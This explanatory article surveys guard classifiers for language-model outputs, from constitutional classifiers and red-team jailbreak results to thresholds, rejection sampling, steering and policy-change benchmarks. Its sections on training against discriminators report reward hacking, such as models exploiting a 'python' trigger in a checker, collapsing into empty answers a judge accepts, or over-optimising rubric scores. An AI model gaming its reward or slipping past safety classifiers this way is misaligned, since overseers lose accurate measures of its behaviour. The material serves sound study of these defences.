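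Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. They then reduced computation by screening in two stages, starting with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the generator has already computed while writing. They estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided those cases.

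| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier with the whole conversation | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious failure, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. No attack succeeded on all eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

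The new system clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that it is more secure. It had one serious failure, while the last-generation system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. If both systems were equally secure per attempt, the new one would still have at most one of the 14 failures about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that expert testers outside the paid programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the version with two-stage classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

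The two refusal figures behind the 87% drop that Anthropic reports, 0.38% and 0.05%, are not directly comparable. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the system flagged. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the last-generation system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the drop.

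### Choosing the threshold

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody chooses a threshold, and the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a reply has probability p of breaking the rule. Letting it through costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a missed violation. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

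(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs the invented airline $1 of a reviewer's time and a missed promise costs $50, the airline should flag any reply whose probability of being a violation is above 1/51, or about 2%. Just above that threshold, about 50 out of 51 flagged replies are acceptable, but flagging them all still saves money. The formula assumes that a correct flag costs nothing. If reviewing a real violation also costs $1, the threshold barely changes, to 1/50. With the error rates from earlier, a day's mistakes would cost 294 × $1 plus 20 × $50, or $1,294, compared with $10,000 if the airline checked nothing.

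This requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the replies scored at 10% are violations. Small errors matter at a threshold as low as 2%. The airline's base rate is also 2%, so a useless discriminator that scored every reply at 2% would flag the entire day's output.

Training on a sample enriched with violations inflates the discriminator's scores in a predictable way. Suppose half of the training examples are violations, compared with 2% of real replies. The odds of a violation are then 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 49 in use, so the airline has to divide the odds implied by each score by 49. Its 2% threshold therefore corresponds to a raw score of about 50%. If the airline applied the 2% threshold to the raw scores, it would stop replies with only a 0.04% chance of being violations. The correction assumes that violations and acceptable replies in the training set resemble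 those in real traffic, so the airline should check the corrected probabilities against a random sample of labelled real replies.

A comparison scorer doesn't produce a probability of violation, so someone has to fit its scores to labelled verdicts to get one. With a rule-reading discriminator, a builder can use the probability the model assigns to the word "violation". But when the model reasons before giving a verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict, so this probability may be close to 0 or 1 even when the model is often wrong. A score of 10% might also correspond to different violation rates under a refund rule and a rule about tone, so the airline should check calibration separately for each rule.

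Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds without estimating the harm of a miss, which would be hard to do for weapons. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms, such as a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. But any threshold t on a calibrated score implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm: C_miss / C_false = (1 − t) / t. A threshold of 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the airline kept a default threshold of 50%, it would be treating a forbidden refund promise as no worse than an unnecessary review.

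## Using the verdict to change the output

The invented airline has to decide what happens to a reply that the discriminator flags. It can block the reply, have the generator write another, or have the generator repair the original. It can also use the discriminator earlier, either to steer the generator word by word or to train it. If the discriminator reads the rules, blocking, regenerating and repairing follow an edited policy immediately, but steering and training usually need another round of training when the rule changes.

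### Blocking

Blocking a reply takes the least computation of the ways to use the verdict, because the generator doesn't have to run again. The customer gets a fixed message instead, such as "I can't answer that here, but an agent will contact you". However, the airline has to hold each reply until the discriminator has checked it, which adds a delay.

The typical failure is withholding good answers. At the error rates given earlier, the airline would block 474 replies a day, and 294 of them (62%) would be acceptable. These false alarms probably cluster on refund questions, so customers who ask about refunds would lose good answers more often than the overall rate of 3%.

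Three rates determine how many violations remain among the replies that pass. Let v be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. A reply is a violation that passes with probability vm, and an acceptable reply that passes with probability (1 − v)(1 − f). Therefore

share of violations among passed outputs = vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f))

For the airline, vm is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 and the other term is 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506, so the share is about 0.21%, or 20 of 9,526 replies. When violations and false alarms are both rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the share is close to vm. Halving the miss rate then roughly halves the share, while the false-alarm rate hardly affects it.

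But the 2% base rate is an average over very different prompts. Drafts answering a question about baggage will almost never contain a refund promise, but half of the drafts the generator could write for a desperate message from a bereaved customer might contain one. The table shows the formula's results for individual prompts, with the same error rates throughout.

| Drafts that violate | Passed drafts that violate | Average drafts until one passes |
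|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.21% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 9.3% | 1.87 |
| 90% | 48% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 |

On the prompt where half the drafts violate, 9.3% of passed drafts are violations, about 45 times the average. An airline that tracked only the average would not notice this, so it should also calculate the percentage for groups of difficult prompts. The real figure may be higher, because the discriminator could easily miss a larger share of violations on these prompts than on ordinary ones.

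### Drawing again

Instead of blocking a flagged draft, the airline can have the generator write new ones until one passes, a method called rejection sampling. On average traffic, this requires only about 5% more drafts. But if every draft for a prompt violates the constraint, the only drafts that pass are violations the discriminator misses. It misses one in ten, so the generator writes ten drafts on average before the customer receives a violation. Even with a limit of three drafts, 27% of customers with such a prompt would receive one.

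Redrawing can also send out more violations than blocking. Suppose all the airline's violations come from 400 of its 10,000 daily prompts, and half the drafts for each of those prompts are violations. Blocking lets 20 violations through. Redrawing answers all 400 prompts, and about 37 of those answers (9.3%) are violations. The extra 17 come from second and later drafts. A flag on the first draft raises the chance that the prompt is one of the 400 from 4% to 39%, so after one or two flags the airline would do better to stop redrawing and send the case to a person.

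These calculations optimistically assume that the discriminator's errors on different drafts are independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. In one, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, although the question's difficulty may explain part of this. If the airline's discriminator always mistakes "we'll make this right on your card" for a harmless remark, redrawing gives the generator more chances to write it.

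### What a guarantee covers

Redrawing becomes expensive when compliant drafts are rare. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, studied how to reduce the cost while still guaranteeing that every output passes a chosen checker. Their ideal is the distribution

g(y) ∝ a(y) · b(y)

Here a(y) is the probability that the original model writes text y, and b(y) is 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting distribution excludes every rejected text and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Sampling from the original model until the checker accepts a draft produces exactly this distribution, but it may take hundreds of drafts.

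Fine-tuning alone can't provide the guarantee, because it never makes any word's probability exactly zero. Kim and colleagues also prove that, in general, no ordinary language model can match g exactly. Checking an output can be much easier than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

Their method, GUARD, trains a second model a′ to approximate g, then redraws from a′ until the checker accepts. If g′ is the distribution of the final outputs, then

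KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first term on the right is the distortion in the final outputs, and the second grows as the system needs more drafts. Neither term can be negative, so training a′ to be closer to g limits both.

In the first experiment, the small model Gemma-2B had to write a 30-token text containing "amazing". After training, the share of drafts the checker accepted rose from one in 435 to one in 2.4, or 41.6%. In the second experiment, GPT-2 had to give an unhappy story a happy ending, defined as a last sentence scoring above 0.98 on a sentiment classifier. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, so the average number of drafts needed to get an accepted one fell from 200 to 3.3.

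Training used 800,000 sampled texts for the first task and 1.5 million for the second. Counting only drafts, the method would save as many as training used after about 1,850 outputs for the first task and 7,600 for the second. Prompting the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, without any training, but it made the texts more alike and clustered the word near the beginning.

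The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. A string match settles whether "amazing" appears, but if the sentiment classifier misread a sad ending, the output would count as a success. If the airline used its discriminator as b, the method would guarantee that no flagged reply went out, but the discriminator would still miss some violations. After a policy change, the airline could keep a′ and replace the checker. Every output would then pass the new check, although a′ might need more drafts because it learned the old rule.

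Most of the airline's prompts don't need this method because about 95% of ordinary drafts already pass. It would be worth considering only for a large group of prompts that rarely produce compliant drafts.

### Repairing from an explanation

A discriminator that can explain a violation gives the generator information it can use to revise its output. In an example from Hoover and colleagues, a rule banned words such as "accurate" and "detailed" unless the user mentioned OpenAI. GPT-4.1-mini used both words anyway. DynaGuard's explanation quoted them, and the revised reply left them out.

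The DynaGuard paper tested whether feedback could repair answers on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that code can check, such as a request for a bulleted list. The small model Ministral-8B wrote the answers, and DynaGuard checked them, using each prompt's instructions as the policy. When DynaGuard flagged an answer, Ministral received its explanation and tried again. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guard models produced no gain, with scores between 56.7% and 57.3%.

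Ministral got 232 answers wrong on the first attempt. DynaGuard flagged 157 of them, but Ministral then corrected only 32. Of the 200 that stayed wrong, DynaGuard had flagged 125 and missed 75. Ministral was most successful at fixing bulleted lists, where 18.8% improved, and never fixed a JSON error.

DynaGuard also flagged 43 of the 309 correct answers, and Hoover and colleagues don't report whether revision spoiled any of these. Even if it spoiled none, the final accuracy calculated from the counts is 63.0%, slightly below the headline figure. They also report no run in which Ministral tried again without an explanation, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

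A script would have caught every failure on this benchmark. Explanations are more useful for constraints like the refund rule, which code can't check.

If the airline's generator also fixed about 20% of flagged violations, 143 of the 180 would still break the rule after revision. Even if no acceptable reply became a violation, about 30% of the revised replies would be violations, so the airline would have to check them all again. The second check would miss about 14 violations, in addition to the 20 that the first check missed.

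Each repair requires an explanation, another draft and another check, and the customer waits for all three. A repair typically fails because the generator rewords the promise without removing it. If the explanation quotes "your refund is on its way", the generator may write "the money is on its way".

### Steering word by word

The first few words of a reply can already make a violation likely, and it is wasteful to finish the draft before doing anything about it. Steering uses the discriminator while the generator is choosing each word. It applies Bayes' rule, the identity behind *Plug and Play Language Models*, to one word at a time:

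P(next word | text so far, complies) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(complies | text so far and next word)

The generator supplies the first factor and the discriminator estimates the second. The system then rescales the products for all candidate words so they add up to 1.

Suppose the airline's reply begins "Your refund", and the generator is considering only two next words.

| Next word | Generator's probability | Estimated chance of compliance | Product | New probability |
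|---|---|---|---|---|
| will | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| request | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

"Will" probably leads to a promise, while "request" probably leads to a harmless statement about the refunds team. Steering this one word raises the chance of a compliant reply from 41% to 66%.

With exact estimates, steering every word would rule out violations altogether. Each step multiplies the text's probability by the chance of compliance after the new word, divided by the chance before it. When these ratios are multiplied together over a whole text, everything cancels except

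P(complies | finished text) / P(complies)

The numerator is 1 for a compliant text and 0 for a violation. Perfect steering would therefore produce the same distribution g as redrawing, without discarding any drafts.

This method comes from FUDGE. To train its predictor, Yang and Klein cut texts off at every point and labelled each fragment by whether the complete text had the desired attribute. The predictor can therefore help the generator prepare for later words. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, FUDGE wrote "pretty" before finishing with "clear". Developers can combine roughly independent constraints by adding the logarithms of their estimated probabilities.

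FUDGE needs the generator's word probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not be able to get. Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most likely words at each step, but a 100-word reply would still require up to 20,000 estimates, compared with one verdict for blocking. The predictor therefore has to be small, and a small predictor will probably struggle with fare rules. FUDGE can't guarantee compliance, because the predictor makes errors and scores only 200 possible words at each step. The text may also get worse. On the couplet task, an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

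A stricter method is to choose each token so that the constraint is never broken. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes this as the dominant approach to constrained generation. It suits constraints that code can test on unfinished text, such as valid JSON. But testing every candidate takes a lot of computation, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and a token that is allowed now may leave no good way to finish the text.

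Blocking words during generation can also distort the output. Suppose half of the airline's replies begin with "We will" and half with "You can", and that 90% of the first group make a promise while none of the second group do. Only 9% of the compliant replies then begin with "We will". If the system blocks the forbidden word only when the promise is about to appear, half of the replies still begin that way, and most of these have to end in text to which the generator gave a low probability.

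The 2025 method tests only the candidates it samples, which typically takes orders of magnitude fewer checks. It also calculates weights that another sampling step can use to correct the distortion. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from a complete sample and apply the constraint to the whole sequence. They tested this on removing toxic language and on sudoku. Anthropic's classifiers are closer to FUDGE, but they use their estimates to stop the answer rather than to choose its words.

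### Training the generator against the discriminator

The airline could also use the verdict as a reward to train the generator with reinforcement learning. After training, more drafts pass, and generating a reply takes no more compute than before. But training is expensive, and the airline has to repeat it when the rule changes. The typical failure is that the generator learns what the discriminator accepts instead of what the policy requires.

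Random errors do surprisingly little damage. If a passed draft earns a reward of 1 and a flagged draft earns 0, an acceptable draft earns 0.97 on average and a violation earns 0.10. The difference is 1 − m − f = 0.87. In theory, random errors slow learning by this factor, and learning stops only if the difference reaches zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and the trained model scored 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. But other models are more sensitive to errors, and one collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

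Errors that the generator can trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment, the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained "python". Training reinforced the use of that word, and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Loopholes can also arise without being planted. When a language model judged answers to a set of maths problems, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

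The airline might not see this in its own figures. Suppose training reduces the share of drafts that violate from 2% to 0.5%, but the discriminator misses 60% of the remaining violations because of their wording. The number of violations reaching customers would rise from 20 to 30 a day, but the discriminator would catch only 20 a day instead of 180, which would look like a great improvement.

### Why harder optimisation favours errors

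A similar problem arises without training if the airline generates many drafts and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the point where raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

For example, suppose half of the drafts violate the rule and the discriminator gives every draft a compliance score. Acceptable drafts average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Violations average 0, with a standard deviation of 2 because the discriminator scores them less consistently. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, 24% of the drafts that score above 2 are violations. Only about one draft in 265 scores above 5, but 82% of those are violations. A moderate search therefore improves the output, but a long one mostly finds violations whose scores are far too high.

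*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It uses the scores alone to derive a warning sign for when further sampling becomes risky. The early-stopping method is meant for cases where the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so it may not work when incorrect answers score higher on average.

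Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label data for smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the language model's outputs rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

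They described the large model's score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the errors overtake it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain has disappeared. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. No people judged the outputs, so the study measures how one model's scores diverge from another's.

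### Measurements from 2026

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and written criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to decide which criteria each answer met. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three frontier models rejected.

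| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on medical answers. The two rates have different denominators, but the contrast still shows why a test on ordinary outputs poorly predicts how well a discriminator will work as a training signal. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

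The most common kind of wrong credit, at 33%, went to answers that supplied only one of the two things a criterion required. This is another reason to ask one question per rule.

A stronger judge didn't fix gaps in the criteria. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the written criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for things an answer should include, and only 8.6% was for errors or things it should avoid.

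The airline's policy has the opposite bias because it mostly lists things to avoid. A generator trained only to comply with it could learn to answer every refund question with "I can't help with that". The reward therefore also has to give credit for answering the customer, much as Glaese and colleagues combined rule violations with human preferences to train Sparrow.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and their panel consists of language models that may share blind spots. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found a similar divergence when it trained a model to give the reasons for a decision and measured the true score throughout with an exact checker. After 150 steps of training against a deliberately weakened checker, the weak checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact checker for the same number of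 steps raised the true score to 0.871 on average. With only 96 test cases, the gap between the two scores is more certain than the size of the fall.

### Limiting the damage

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a stronger discriminator reduced wrong credits the most, though it costs more to run. The type of discriminator may also matter, as Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the model learned during training to exploit a checker that writes out its judgement but not a classifier that only returns a score.

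Another remedy is to stop training earlier. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the generator for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the best score available at a given distance. It is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's score usually keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a panel. The generator writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the signal correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. Stopping at the signal's peak would have avoided most of the wasted training with the weak judge.

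Developers can also combine several discriminators and be cautious where they disagree, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a practical way to allow for uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it and are expensive to maintain. It proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-n that needs only one reward model. Adding judges may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes.

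Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria to penalise faults that the original list left out, but they haven't tested this. Somebody has to notice the faults first, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a tool that searches training outputs for signs of exploitation, which can include flattery, self-praise and padding.

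The discriminator also needs new human labels as the generator changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. The airline should therefore have people label some of the highest-scoring replies during training, when the generator is most likely to have found wording that the discriminator wrongly accepts. It should keep some of these labels out of the discriminator's training data so it can still measure the true violation rate.

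## Testing whether a discriminator follows a changed rule

A rule-reading discriminator doesn't always change its verdicts when its policy changes. It may have learned during training that a certain kind of reply is usually a violation, and it may keep flagging such replies after the policy permits them. To detect this, the owner has to test the discriminator on cases whose correct verdict changed with the policy.

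### Changed and unchanged cases

Suppose the invented airline gives its discriminator the whole refund policy, including the time limit, which a script would normally check. On 1 March the free-cancellation period rises from 24 hours to 48. The airline collects 1,000 replies and labels them under the new policy. In 200 of them, the assistant promised a refund that only the new limit permits, so the correct verdict changes from "violation" to "acceptable". The correct verdict on the other 800 stays the same.

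Three very different discriminators could all score 80% on this test.

| Invented discriminator | Changed cases correct, of 200 | Unchanged cases correct, of 800 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 0 | 800 | 80% |
| Follows the change but makes errors everywhere | 160 | 640 | 80% |
| Accepts every refund promise | 200 | 600 | 80% |

The airline should therefore report the changed and unchanged cases separately. The problem would be even harder to see in a random sample of traffic, because few replies fall between the old limit and the new one. If one reply in 500 fell in that range, a discriminator that ignored the change would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

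The cases whose correct label stays the same should include some close to the time limit, such as a refund promised 12 hours after purchase and another promised 60 hours after. The 60-hour case tests whether the discriminator applies the new limit or accepts more refund promises in general. Replies about baggage would raise the score without testing this.

A discriminator that accepts every promise gets all 200 changed cases right because their verdicts all change in the same direction. To correct for this, the airline can run each reply under both policies and count it as correct only when both verdicts are right. Discriminators that ignore the change or accept every promise then score zero on the changed cases. It would also help to test a revision that makes the policy stricter, such as the legal department's decision that "you should get your money back" is a promise. Ant Group's *SingGuard*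 (2026), which introduces a family of rule-reading models, includes 2,000 test cases in which the verdict stays safe, stays unsafe, or changes in either direction.

Ordinary traffic won't supply 200 changed cases quickly. The airline can make them by taking real replies that promise a refund and altering the purchase time in the booking record. If it has stored the answers to its separate factual questions, code can work out the correct verdict under any new time limit without more labelling. Two hundred cases are enough to detect a discriminator that ignores the change, but too few to compare discriminators with similar scores, since a score of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 93%.

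### Exceptions and conditions in SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models apply policies given to them as text. The benchmark, released in June, has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000.

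At level 0, a policy has about 16 independent rules. Some apply directly to what the chatbot did, while others are distractors on the same topic that its behaviour doesn't trigger. Level 1 adds exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can make acceptable behaviour a violation, for about 29 rules in total. In one example, a user's questions about research and location data trigger a requirement for written consent, so the chatbot breaks a rule it would otherwise have met. Level 2 has about 33 rules of the same kinds but uses entirely fictional concepts, so that a model can't rely on safety rules it already knows.

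The model has to name every rule the conversation violates, usually five to seven of them. The strictest measure is exact match, the share of cases in which the model names all the violated rules and no others.

| Model, given the whole policy | Exact match, level 0 | Exact match, level 1 | Exact match, level 2 | Average matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 54.2% |
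| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% | 49.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 23.6% |

The average matching rate is more lenient. If G is the number of rules actually violated, an answer matches at threshold τ when

max(rules wrongly named, rules missed) ≤ (1 − τ) × G, rounded down

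The rate averages the results for τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If a conversation violates six rules, and the model misses one and wrongly names another, its answer matches at 0.7 and 0.8 but not at 0.9 or 1, so it gets half credit. A model that misses two of the six gets no credit.

A third measure, the disagreement rate, is the number of wrongly named and missed rules divided by the number of rules in either the model's list or the correct one. In the half-credit example, that is 2 out of 7, or 29%. GPT-5.5's disagreement rates were 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% at the three levels.

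These rates imply that GPT-5.5 got an estimated 4% or so of individual rules wrong at both level 0 and level 1. If its errors were independent, a model that judged 96.3% of rules correctly would get a whole 16-rule policy right 54% of the time and a 29-rule policy right 34% of the time. Longer policies could therefore account for most of GPT-5.5's fall from level 0 to level 1, even if its error rate per rule stayed the same. At level 2, its error rate per rule rises to between 6% and 9%. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two rule-reading models, the error rate already rises at level 1, from about 7% to at least 11%.

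### Where the models went wrong

At level 0, distractors caused few of the errors. More often, a model matched words in the conversation to a rule without checking who had said them or whether the sentence negated them. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had negated it or attributed it to someone else. At the invented airline, a similar mistake would be to flag "I can't tell you that you'll get a refund" because it contains "you'll get a refund".

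Exceptions were the main source of errors at level 1 for most models. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, while overlooking details that ruled it out. For example, the airline's policy allows a refund promise if the airline has cancelled the flight. If a customer asked what would happen if the airline cancelled, a discriminator that reacted to the word "cancelled" would allow a refund promise for a flight that was still due to leave.

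Errors on conditions were more prominent at level 2, especially for the weaker models. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 listed the conditions themselves as violated instead of using them to decide whether the chatbot had broken the rules they modified. It had handled the same kind of condition correctly at level 1, in ordinary language.

### Limits of the SafePyramid scores

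Language models wrote both the conversations and the policies. After one model wrote a policy, three others checked it, and their majority vote decided which rules the conversation violated. Human experts then reviewed random samples in two rounds. They agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, and the team removed the cases the experts disputed. Nobody measured how accurately trained people would do the same task.

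Even rare labelling errors matter when a case has 33 labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong, independently of one another, about 28% of the level 2 policies would contain at least one mistake, and a perfect model could score at most about 72% on exact match. The scores also leave out cases the model refused to judge (7.9% for GPT-5.5), where the airline would get no verdict.

The 12.9% comes from a deliberately difficult test and doesn't predict performance on a normal policy, since few organisations write policies about fictional concepts. The task is also stricter than most businesses need. The airline mainly wants to know whether a reply breaks any rule, and a model that finds five of six violations answers that correctly. But the average case contains several violations, so the scores are little help in estimating how often a model would flag conversations that break no rule.

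SafePyramid comes close to testing whether a model updates its verdict when a rule changes, because adding exceptions and conditions can change the correct verdict on a rule while the conversation stays the same. But the main results give a separate score for each level, so they don't show how often a model reversed its verdict when it should have.

### One image under several policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures these reversals directly, using images. A photograph containing nudity may be acceptable under a medical-education policy and forbidden under a family-safety one. The paper's July benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases. All but three of the images appear in both acceptable and forbidden cases.

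The benchmark's paired score starts from two cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts only if the model gets both right:

score for one image and risk = pairs with both verdicts right / all pairs with opposite verdicts

The final score averages this over all combinations of image and risk. A model that flags everything scores zero, but if half the cases were violations, its F1 score would still be about 67%, because of its perfect recall and 50% precision.

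| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get both verdicts in a pair right about 25% of the time. GuardReasoner and SafeGuard score far lower because they usually give an image the same verdict under both policies. GuardReasoner would rank slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on F1 alone, although GPT-5.4's paired score is 14 times as high.

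PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model, and half of the test uses the same families of policies as its training data. On the 12 policies they kept out of training, it followed policy changes better than Gemini, with a paired score of 70.4% compared with 55.9%. But Gemini judged more of the individual cases correctly, 78.3% to 69.9%, so a buyer would need to see both figures.

To create the labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settled disagreements, and code then applied each policy to the facts. When people judged the test cases without seeing the labels, their judgments matched the labels 88% to 90% of the time. In a separate audit of data quality, 95% of the cases examined passed.

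### Removing the rule that a reply breaks

In May 2026, Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*) altered the text benchmark that Hoover and colleagues had made to test DynaGuard. They didn't reword any rules. In half of the cases, they shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict. In 30% of the cases with violations, they deleted every rule that the conversation broke, so the correct verdict became "safe".

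DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original test to 59.5% on the altered one. Li and colleagues' own model, LPG-4B, fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. They had trained it on shuffled lists of rules, so the altered test suited it.

In separate experiments on DynaGuard-8B, shuffling the rules in another test set lowered the model's average accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. When the researchers deleted only the rules that a conversation violated, DynaGuard-8B correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with no training as a guard, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

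Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training eroded its ability to reason about policies. This may be right, but they compared DynaGuard-8B with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rather than the 8-billion-parameter version it was trained from. Their test also only deletes rules, so the correct answer after a deletion is always "safe", which may favour a model that seldom flags anything. Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of only 23.0% on the original benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1% on the altered one. A fairer test would also add rules that turn acceptable conversations into violations.

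The airline might also change its rules by deleting one, such as a ban on the assistant mentioning vouchers. A discriminator that behaved as DynaGuard-8B did would keep flagging many of the replies that mention vouchers, and reviewers might not realise that the rule had been deleted.

### Training on one case under opposing rules

Each of DynaGuard's new training conversations had only one policy, so the model could learn that certain conversations are bad without learning that the verdict depends on the policy. Training on the same conversation under opposing policies removes this shortcut.

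Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard this way. Each pair consists of one image with a policy that blocks it and another that permits it. Besides the usual loss for each verdict, they added a loss for the pair:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(permit)])

Here s(block) and s(permit) are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the blocking and permitting policies. The loss reaches zero once s(block) exceeds s(permit) by a margin m. A model that gives the image the same score under both policies always receives the full penalty.

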